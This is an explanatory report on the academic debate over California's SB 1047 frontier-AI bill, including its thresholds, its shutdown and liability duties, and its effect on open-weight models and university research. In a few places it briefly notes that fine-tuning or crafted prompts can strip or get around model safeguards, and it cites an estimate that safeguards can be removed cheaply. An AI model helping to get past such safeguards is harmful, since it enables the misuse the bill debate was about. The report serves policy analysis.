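# Academic opposition to California's SB 1047 and the defence of open AI research

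## What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it, both houses of the Legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Industry associations opposed it, and prominent professors campaigned on both sides. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the bill would damage open-source AI and university research. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported it. The two sides disagreed partly about what the bill would require and of whom, which can be checked against its text.

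### Frontier models, open weights and universities

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Because capability is hard to rank, the research group Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training computation when it came out. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

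An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A company can instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell access. People in the 2024 debate usually called open-weight models "open source", though in the strict sense that term also requires releasing the training code and data, which companies rarely do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which four came with open-source training code. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies.

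University researchers seldom train models at this scale. Stanford HAI counts one notable model from academia in 2025 and 87 from industry. Academics mostly study and adapt models that companies release. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large models that serve as a base for many uses. Academics led 4,851 of them. Researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models more than any others, and only 13.3% of the papers dealt with pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model. The median accepted paper used four graphics chips. That median is uncertain because only about one paper in six gave a number, and many of the authors the team surveyed had used more chips than they had reported. But even forty chips would be far too few to train a frontier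 model.

Researchers who have a model's weights can do work that a chat window does not allow, such as inspecting the model's internal states or retraining it on their own data. Those without the hardware can use free public services such as the US National Deep Inference Fabric, which *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that open weights also help with replication, because a downloaded copy does not change and colleagues can share it, whereas a company may withdraw a closed model or alter it without changing the version name. A law that made companies more reluctant to publish weights could therefore hurt universities even if it never applied to them.

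### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached the governor, would have regulated "covered models". These were models whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and used computation costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Developers would have assessed the cost themselves, and their assessment had to be reasonable. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations by regulation, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models that included two academics and a member of the open-source community. The agency could not have changed the $100 million threshold, which would only have risen with inflation.

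No publicly known model had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP when the Legislature voted. The first in Epoch AI's dataset estimated to exceed that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Meta's largest open-weight model in the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, ignoring the bill's cost condition.

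The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became a "developer", with a developer's duties, only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost above $10 million. The cost threshold came late; in June the rule had only a computation threshold, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, shows. Wiener later pointed to the $10 million threshold as a response to the open-source community, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

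Below that level, the original developer remained responsible, and its duties extended to "covered model derivatives". These were unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies modified in ways other than fine-tuning, and copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Read literally, the bill treated a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million as neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting slip, since cheap fine-tuning can easily strip out a model's safeguards. The developer's safety plan still had to address fine-tuning of any size.

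The bill allowed any "person" to be a developer, which it defined as individuals, companies, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization". Stanford, a private university, fits that definition, but it is arguable whether the University of California, a public one, does.

### The thresholds in dollars

A standard approximation puts training computation at six operations per parameter per token, a token being a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Two of the six run the token through the model and four work out how to adjust the weights. The rule reproduces Meta's own figure for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and saw 15.6 trillion tokens:

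6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose now that a university group fine-tunes a covered model of the same size on one billion tokens, the equivalent of several thousand books:

6 × 405 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 1/12,000 of the fine-tuning threshold. The cost in dollars can be estimated by assuming that one chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and rents for $2.50 an hour. These figures are not in the bill, but they are plausible for a leading data-centre chip of 2024.

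| Computation | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 405-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1,700 | $4,200 |
| The bill's fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 | 21 million | $52 million |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 26 million | $66 million |
| The bill's training threshold | 10^26 | 69 million | $174 million |

The result for fine-tuning would hold even if the assumptions were far off. If the price were ten times higher, the academic project would cost $42,000. To reach 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the group would have to fine-tune on about 12 trillion tokens, four-fifths of what Meta used to train the model. A laboratory with four such chips would need nearly 2,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

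The estimate for the training threshold is more sensitive to chip prices. If chips rented for less than about $1.44 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost under $100 million and the bill would not cover the model. Computation tends to get cheaper, so over time the bill's coverage would probably have depended on the $100 million condition.

### What developers had to do

The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would be a serious enough crime, and other grave harms of comparable severity. A harm did not count if the model had merely supplied information that an ordinary person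 could reasonably find elsewhere, or had not materially contributed to what other software did. The bill did not cover bias or ordinary fraud.

Before training a covered model, its developer would have had to put cybersecurity protections in place and build the capability for a "full shutdown", which opponents called a kill switch. In the final text, this meant stopping training and all copies of the model under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for unreasonable risks of critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modification by others, and when it would shut the model down. The bill also required the developer to name senior staff responsible for the protocol, review it every year, and publish a copy with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety.

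Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer would then have had to take "reasonable care" to install safeguards. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, so the developer's conduct would have been compared with what a careful developer does, and a catastrophe would not by itself have proved a violation. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained, but it would not have needed an agency's permission before release.

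Once a model was in use, the developer would have had to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours and submit a signed statement of compliance each year. From 1 January 2026, it would also have had to hire an independent auditor annually and publish a redacted version of the audit report.

The bill would also have regulated operators of very large computing clusters, mainly by requiring them to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model. This applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, the peak speed of around 100,000 leading 2024 chips, so university clusters were too small to be covered.

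### Enforcement, whistleblowers and CalCompute

The Attorney General could have sued developers who broke these rules. Civil penalties for breaching the safety duties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $17 million and $52 million for the $174 million model above. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders, and the clause on court orders did not require harm to have occurred. In judging reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers.

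The bill would have protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about violations or unreasonable risks of critical harm. The protection would have included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing such risks, and it would have applied even when the reported danger came from a model too small to be covered by the rest of the bill. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

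For universities, the most attractive item was CalCompute, a proposed public cloud computing cluster. Senator Scott Wiener's office overstated this provision when it announced, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, that the bill "would also establish" the cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. The bill would have set up a 14-member consortium to design a framework for CalCompute, within the University of California if possible, and to report on costs and funding by 1 January 2026. Even this part would have taken effect only if a later state budget paid for it, so academics were weighing the bill's legal duties against a cluster that had no funding yet.

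### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and ten amended versions followed before the final one, according to the legislative record in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May. The professors joined the public debate in August, when the 3 July version was current. On 6 August, Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* that the bill would stifle open-source development and academic research. A day later, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) urged state leaders to pass what they considered a minimal law, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Bengio (2024) replied directly to Li's article on 15 August in *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect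 consumers and innovation*.

An Assembly committee approved the bill with substantial amendments on 15 August, and the amended text was published on 19 August. After further changes on 22 August, the Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by size. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on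 an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that it was not California's place to act.

Newsom did not cite open-source development or harm to university research as a reason for the veto. His closest remark, about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", could refer to either or to neither. In the veto message, he described research institutions as a reason for California's lead in AI and academia as a partner in finding a better approach. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), a press release issued the same day, named three such partners who would help the state develop "workable guardrails" for AI: Li; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar,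 president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

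## The academic cases against and for the bill

### Li's objections

Companies and investors had been attacking SB 1047 for months when Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, published her article. She wrote on behalf of the public sector, universities and small companies, which she considered already at a disadvantage to the tech giants. She called the bill "well-meaning" and said she favoured AI legislation in general.

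Her first concern was that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold the original developer liable as well as the culprit. She argued that no developer can foresee everything people will do with a model, least of all a novice programmer or a small start-up, so developers would protect themselves by doing less.

The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down. Li thought this would discourage people from building on open models, because programmers would hesitate to write code for a model or collaborate if they feared that its maker could delete it. The shutdown requirement could therefore reduce demand for open models, in addition to the risk that liability would stop companies from releasing them.

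Fei-Fei Li predicted that SB 1047 would be a "death knell" for academic AI. She wrote that computer science students learn by studying open-weight models, and that academics already have much less data and computing power than large companies.

Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's size threshold, but she called the threshold arbitrary and warned that it would apply to universities if the country rebalanced public and private investment in AI. She wanted that rebalancing, and had urged President Biden to adopt a "moonshot mentality" towards AI education and research. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had raised a related problem in July. He told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that public bodies, charities or coalitions of researchers might also train models that the bill would cover. He considered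 such models indispensable to the scientific understanding of AI, though the public hears little about them.

What alarmed Li most was an omission. The bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

### How duties on companies could affect universities

Li's article is clearer that universities would lose access to models than about how this would happen. The mechanism matters because universities were so far below the bill's thresholds that in the near term it could have hurt them only indirectly.

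Suppose a company has spent $150 million training a model and must decide whether to publish the weights. If it keeps them and sells access, it can watch for misuse, repair a faulty safeguard overnight and cut off a dangerous customer, none of which it can do once the weights are public. Yet the company would owe the same legal duty in both cases, so publishing would carry more legal risk. It also earns little directly from a model it gives away, so even a modest risk might tip the decision. The company could keep the model private, publish a weaker one or wait, leaving a university group that had planned to study the model unable to do so.

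Opponents who signed the *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (2024) in September made versions of this argument in their comments. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia, wrote that the open-source community relies on models that big organisations have already trained, and that the bill would make it "far too risky" for them to publish weights. Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, added that AI safety research needs open models. Two Democratic members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), told the Speaker of the Assembly that even as amended, the bill would still give developers of highly capable systems an incentive to keep them closed.

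This argument concerns companies above the $100 million threshold, so pointing to the threshold does not rebut it. Its weakness is that nobody knew how large the effect would be. That depended on how a few companies, above all Meta, would balance the added legal risk against their reasons for publishing model weights, and Li offered no estimate.

### Other academic opponents

In the same week as Li's article, AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California (USC) issued a joint statement against the bill. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill, reported that the signers included faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at Berkeley, Davis, Los Angeles, Riverside, San Diego, Santa Barbara and Santa Cruz. It mentioned only postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from Stanford and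 USC, and did not say how many people signed. Researchers at Caltech wrote a separate letter opposing the bill.

Unlike Li, the signers of the joint statement disputed the science behind the bill. They criticised the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting" and of attempts to assess what models can do, and they called the bill's benefits hypothetical. The objection was also practical, because a developer's duties depended on whether its model posed an unreasonable risk, and a developer that could not reliably measure that risk could not be sure it was complying. Lofgren and Eshoo likewise described the available standards, benchmarks and evaluations as "significantly underdeveloped".

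The researchers also considered the "near-term carve outs for open-weight models" insufficient. Wiener had already amended the bill in response to complaints from open-source developers. TIME reported that the bill as it then stood freed original developers from the shutdown duty once a model left their control, and limited their liability when others modified it significantly. The signers presumably called the carve-outs "near-term" because they thought this relief would not last as models grew.

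Andrew Ng, who founded Google's Brain research team and taught at Stanford, objected to the bill's basic design. Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone*, compared AI models to electric motors, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for bombs, they would shut down or make only motors too small to be useful, and the public would lose blenders and dialysis machines. Ng wanted regulators to set rules for applications, whose risks they can assess one by one, and not for the underlying technology. He cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, for the view that safety is a property of applications and not of models. He added that nobody knows how to build a model that people cannot adapt to harmful uses, because fine-tuning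 removes the safeguards of open models and users get around those of closed models with carefully written prompts.

In a second letter, *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), Ng focused on the bill's vagueness. Developers would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they had analysed the harms their model might cause, although leading researchers were unsure what those harms were. Years later, when views on AI had changed, a jury might decide that safeguards that had seemed reasonable at release were not. Large companies could pay lawyers and auditors to reduce this risk, but many open-source teams have no revenue, and Ng expected some developers not to release their most advanced work. He also feared that lobbyists would capture the proposed Frontier Model Division, whose five-member board could have changed the fine-tuning threshold. Legislators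 removed the division and the perjury clause in August, but developers still could not have known in advance what a court would consider reasonable.

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, discussed the bill's final text in Stanford Law School's September interview *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* He thought that people who feared rogue AI were mostly confusing the ability to sound intelligent with real intelligence. He accepted that some projects, such as autonomous weapons, posed real risks, but called it overkill to apply the bill's safeguards to an AI designed to write poetry. The example is a little unfair, since a model that cost over $100 million to train would be unlikely to be used only for poetry. Lemley also argued that developers who release their code cannot track what others change in it or make sure that an off switch still works. He thought the amendments had helped,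 but that compliance would still be a significant burden. He preferred national or global rules, but admitted that Congress was unlikely to pass any.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was the first signatory of the *Open Letter*. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, signed it as a professor at New York University. Goldman counted LeCun, Ng and Li among the critics who said the bill's focus on models would leave developers afraid of liability for what their customers did. After the veto, in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), Ng named LeCun among those instrumental in defeating the bill.

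The *Open Letter* is only a few sentences long. Its signers wanted regulation "grounded in evidence" and warned that SB 1047 would stifle open-source development and discourage investment. By 16 September it had 228 signatures. About 20 signers gave a university affiliation, including nine professors. Most of the others were company founders, engineers and investors. Some of the professors added their own reasons. Surya Ganguli of Stanford asked the governor to regulate use cases and not to make people "scared to develop and release open source models". William Wang of UC Santa Barbara feared that the bill would divert resources from teaching and research at the University of California, though he did not explain how.

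### The 7 August letter and Bengio's reply

The four professors who wrote to the state's leaders on 7 August were at least as prominent. Bengio and Hinton had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI, and Lessig had founded Creative Commons, which provides free licences for sharing creative work.

Bengio and colleagues began by arguing that people could misuse more capable models to attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, and that the risk would grow as companies built AI agents that act without human direction. They admitted that the nature and timing of these risks were uncertain, but judged them "probable and significant enough" to require safety testing. They also saw a real possibility that some catastrophic risks would emerge within years. Some investors had dismissed these risks as science fiction. The professors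 replied that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. But this reply leaves out the cost of compliance. A company has to pay for tests, audits and lawyers even if the danger is imaginary, and it might avoid some of that expense by not publishing a model.

The professors thought the bill asked for the "bare minimum" given the danger, and complained that AI systems that could cause a catastrophe faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers". The bill relied on companies to assess their own risks and involved neither licensing nor strict liability (liability without fault). Large companies had already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and the professors considered similar rules in Europe and China more restrictive. They also thought it absurd to expect companies to abandon California, because the bill would apply to any developer that did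 business there, wherever it had its headquarters.

The professors strongly endorsed the bill's whistleblower protections, citing employees' accounts of reckless development at some companies. They would have preferred federal regulation, but Congress was gridlocked, and the Supreme Court had just weakened federal agencies by ending *Chevron* deference, the rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

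The letter answers the complaint that start-ups would leave the state but does not discuss open-weight models or universities. It also does not respond to Li, which Bengio did in his own article on 15 August.

Bengio wrote that he had supported open source all his life but did not think it was always good. His example was an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but nobody could take the model back once it had been released. He argued that much more capable models were coming and that lawmakers had to act before their release.

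He contradicted Li on the shutdown duty, writing that it covered only models under the developer's control and that the drafters had made this exception so that open-source developers could comply. But he said that compliance for open models "much more advanced than those that exist today" would not be a "trivial box-checking exercise" like banning illegal activity in the terms of service.

This was a partial concession to Li. The bill might hinder a developer who wanted to publish the weights of a very capable model, and some models might remain closed as a result. Bengio could accept that because he did not think the developer alone should decide. He wanted a democratic process to determine when the risks of release outweigh the benefits, rather than the whims of "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident".

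It is debatable how far SB 1047 would have provided such a process. Elected legislators would have set the standard, but each company would still have judged its own model first. Bengio praised the bill for relying on self-assessment and also wrote that corporations must not "grade their own homework". These statements are compatible only because the law would have let others check and enforce the company's assessment. He did not respond to Li's points about students or bias.

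### Lessig and Marcus

Lessig was an unexpected ally for people who wanted limits on open release, because he had served on the boards of the Free Software Foundation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaign for open software and digital rights. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he compared an open-weight model to a bomb that its maker gives away for free, with no sure way to defuse it. In a July essay for *The Economist*, excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024), he had accepted that people learn from model weights, but said that this benefit must be weighed against the risk of misuse, which at some point becomes "clearly too great".

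Lessig's fullest defence of the bill, *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024), came on 30 August, just after the bill had passed. He was answering members of Congress whose objections overlapped with Li's. He denied that a developer would be liable merely because someone misused its model, and argued that reasonable care is the ordinary duty everyone else already bears. Open-source programmers have long used licences to avoid paying for economic harm their software causes, which he thought might make sense for ordinary losses but not for catastrophes.

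Lessig compared the shutdown capability to a circuit breaker in an electrical grid, which nobody thinks ruins the market for electrical products. He argued that a company that builds its product on an unreasonably dangerous model could itself be sued, so it should prefer a model that someone can shut down. He concluded that the bill would make open models safer and encourage more companies to build on them.

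That works well for copies that the original developer runs on its own servers, but less well for the downloaded copies that most concerned Li. The bill did not require developers to be able to stop a model that others had downloaded, so its shutdown requirement would neither have threatened nor protected a laboratory running its own copy.

Lessig also answered the complaint that the bill ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. He wrote that legislators do not reject a wildfire bill because it fails to address floods, and that California had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many aimed at those other AI problems.

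Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wrote an open letter to Li. He thought she had misdescribed the bill, which listed specific and very serious harms and did not ask developers to predict every use of a model. Like Bengio, he understood the shutdown duty to exempt open models that had left the developer's control. He also objected to the term "little tech" for a company that can spend $100 million on one training run.

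He also pressed her for an alternative. Li said she supported AI governance, but she had made no concrete proposal for preventing mass casualties or large cyberattacks. With no other serious plan on offer, Marcus favoured SB 1047. This is a fair challenge to Li, though an opponent could reply that a harmful bill is not worth passing just because nobody has written a better one. His point about the $100 million also does not refute her indirect argument, since she could agree that the bill imposed duties only on rich companies and still expect those companies to publish less.

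Other academics backed the bill later. In early September a group that included Lessig called it a "solid step forward" but admitted that it did not cover every risk, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The bill's sponsors eventually counted more than 70 academic researchers as supporters, according to Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Neither this count nor the list of people asking for a veto shows what most academics thought, because both camps collected names from people who already agreed with them.

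### Where the two sides part

Some of the dispute was about what the bill required. Li and Marcus contradicted each other on whether its shutdown duty threatened people who had downloaded a model, and a reader could settle the question by checking the version of the bill in print when they wrote.

They also disagreed about whom the bill would burden. Supporters pointed to the handful of rich companies that would have had legal duties, while opponents pointed to the students, laboratories and start-ups that used what those companies gave away. The text of the bill cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how companies would have reacted.

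The dispute over the reality of the risks was partly about the burden of proof. The University of California researchers wanted scientific evidence before the state imposed costs. Lessig replied that nobody claimed AI had already caused mass casualties, and that the bill was meant to prevent them. Publishing weights is irreversible, which strengthens the case for acting early but does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

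The last disagreement was over whether to regulate models or their uses. Some academics wanted the law to target harmful uses, and the Carnegie Endowment noted that large developers did too. Ng's approach suits a product such as a medical device, which has an identifiable maker and a known purpose. It is harder to apply to a terrorist who has downloaded a model, because punishment would come after the attack. Lofgren and Eshoo argued that federal rules should control the physical tools people need to make weapons. Such controls would do almost nothing to prevent cyberattacks, which require little beyond a computer.

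## Would the bill have harmed open research?

### The kill switch

The 3 July version of the bill is the relevant text for Li's warning about the kill switch. It remained current until 19 August, according to the dates in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).

The problem with the shutdown clause arose in June, when legislators rewrote the definition of a full shutdown. Earlier versions had clearly limited the duty to models under the developer's control, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary for its 18 June hearing defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer". Only the derivatives were explicitly limited to those under the developer's control. Yet the committee also assured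 the open-source community in its analysis that downloaded models would contain no permanent kill switch. In a letter of 1 July to two of the bill's Silicon Valley critics, Wiener (2024) wrote that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear".

In a letter of 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invested in open-source AI companies and opposed the bill, cited the version then in print clause by clause. The firm pointed out that the shutdown duty was limited to models under the developer's control only in the case of derivatives, and concluded that it applied to every covered model, wherever it was running. Brookings was correcting opponents' errors, but it saw the same gap in the wording and called Li's claim "more ambiguous" than a plain misrepresentation.

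Li's reading of the clause as a threat to open models was reasonable, but it was the weaker one. The bill counted unmodified copies as derivatives, and a downloaded model is a copy. If "a covered model" had already meant every copy in the world, legislators would have had no reason to limit the next item in the clause to copies that the developer controlled. Courts also consult legislative history when a statute is ambiguous, as Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged, and the history supported Wiener's reading. Still, a company about to spend $100 million on a model might not want to rely on that argument. Bengio wrote on 15 August that the duty covered only models under the developer's control. He was right about what the drafters intended, but the wording was less clear than he suggested.

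The August amendments also applied the phrase "controlled by a developer" to the covered model, so the objection no longer had any basis in the text. Lemley was right when he said in September that developers cannot make sure an off switch still works in modified code, but the bill could no longer be read as requiring them to.

People who use a model through its maker's servers can lose access overnight, even without a kill-switch law. In 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone (Maldonado, 2026, *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*). A laboratory with its own copy of a model does not face this problem, so academics have good reason to care whether companies keep publishing weights.

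### Who could have been sued

Li feared the bill would harm novice programmers and small start-ups. She was wrong about both the July text and the final one. Both placed the safety duties on developers, and a person became a developer only by training a covered model or by fine-tuning one with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A student who downloaded a covered model and fine-tuned it below that threshold would have had no duties under the bill.

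The bill did not yet include the $10 million floor for fine-tuning on 6 August. The law firm Orrick (2024) described a threshold based only on computation on 19 July, and Andreessen Horowitz quoted the same clause two weeks later. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore literally right that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", but wrong that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. A lightly modified copy was a derivative, and the original developer bore the duties concerning derivatives.

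At 2024 prices the lack of a dollar floor made little difference, because 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost about $50 million. It could have mattered from 2027, when the proposed Frontier Model Division would have been able to change the computation threshold. If the division had lowered it, researchers would have had no dollar floor to protect them. The final text fixed this.

Li was closer to the truth about the companies that did count as developers, since the state could have sued them over a stranger's crime. Suppose someone downloads a covered model, strips out its safeguards and uses it to attack a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. Under the final definitions, the Attorney General would have had to show that:

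- the model had carried out the attack or given precise instructions for it;
- an ordinary person could not reasonably have found those instructions elsewhere;
- the company's creation or release of the model had caused or materially enabled the damage;
- the company had failed to take reasonable care.

On the third point, the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which is unsigned and sympathetic to the bill, predicts that judges would often have asked whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer. A $2 million fraud would have been too small to count as a critical harm, but a company could still have owed a penalty if its breach of safety duties caused such a loss.

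The July text instead required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk. The bill stated that this did not mean certainty, so Li exaggerated when she wrote that developers would have to "predict every possible use" of a model. But Brookings thought reasonable assurance probably demanded more than reasonable care, and courts had much less experience applying it. So companies had more reason to worry on 6 August than at the end of the month.

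Supporters also simplified the bill. Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but according to the committee's summary, the June text also allowed suits over an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings made a similar claim about the final version. That claim is roughly true of the fines but not of court orders.

The bill's final text, which appears in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), would have voided any contract term that waived a developer's liability under the bill or shifted it to users. Open-source licences routinely include disclaimers of this kind. A company could not have protected itself by attaching one to its model's weights, or made a university accept the liability as a condition of downloading them.

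### Publishing weights under a duty of care

The final bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would have been hardest on open-weight developers, because users can remove most safeguards once the weights are public. Brookings reported that determined users could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Whether such a developer had taken reasonable care would therefore have depended mostly on what the model could do without safeguards. A company could have documented its tests and published a model that could do little damage. But if the model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, probably no precaution would have made publication reasonable, and the company would have had to keep the weights private.

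The bill was meant to stop companies from releasing the weights of dangerous models. It would have harmed research where a model's danger was uncertain. Tests of dangerous capabilities are imprecise and a company cannot recall weights once they are released, so cautious lawyers would probably have held back some harmless models too. The exclusion for publicly available information would have helped only partly. Information from another covered model did not count as publicly available, so a company could not have relied on the exclusion just because a competitor's covered model already gave the same dangerous answers.

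The usual reply was that negligence law already required care. Wiener stressed that anyone harmed by a model of any size could sue its developer under existing law, and Brookings argued that the bill's effect on open release mattered only where existing law did not already impose a similar standard. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts govern most software use and generally prevent negligence claims for purely economic losses. That point is reasonable when a business's software fails, but much weaker when an attack cuts off a hospital's power and a patient dies, because the patient never agreed to the software's terms.

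SB 1047 would have added a good deal to negligence law: testing before release, annual audits, fines, a public enforcer, and court orders before any harm had occurred. Because companies can be more careful by publishing less, supporters could not consistently claim that these measures would make companies more careful without affecting their decisions about open release.

It is hard to estimate how much the bill would have reduced open research, and the evidence from 2024 consists mainly of predictions by interested parties. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported opponents' fears that companies such as Meta would close their models, leaving start-ups with nothing to build on. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). Meta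 had an obvious interest in this prediction, but it was also the company whose decision about keeping its models open mattered most.

The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) cited as a precedent Meta's recent decision not to release its advanced multimodal models in Europe because of European rules. The decision shows that regulation can affect Meta's releases. But Meta was avoiding one market, and it could not have escaped SB 1047 just by withholding a model from Californians while still doing business in the state.

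Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) are harder to dismiss as opponents of regulation. All three promote open AI and supported the aim of responsible development, but on 8 August they told Wiener that the bill needed changes to avoid harming the open-source community. Their letter makes it more credible that the July text had defects, though it cannot show how companies would have behaved under the final text.

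Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so no company ever had to decide whether to publish a covered model under it. As a result, nobody knows how many models, if any, universities would have lost access to.

### A future university model

Li also worried about a future in which universities had enough public money to train their own large models. The bill would have applied to a university only if a single training run exceeded both the computation and the cost thresholds. A university that spent $100 million on fifty separate models would therefore have had no duties under the bill, though a national programme that put the same money into one model might have.

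The bill did not exempt academics, although Brookings wrote that it did. Universities were not covered because none trained a large enough model. If one had, its duties might have depended on whether it was public or private. The bill's definition of a "person" clearly covered Stanford, a private corporation. The University of California is also legally a corporation, but a public one, and the definition's closing phrase, "any other nongovernmental organization", implies that everything else on the list is nongovernmental. On that reading, the bill would have applied to Stanford but not to UC Berkeley if each had trained the same model, and it is hard to think of a safety reason for the difference.

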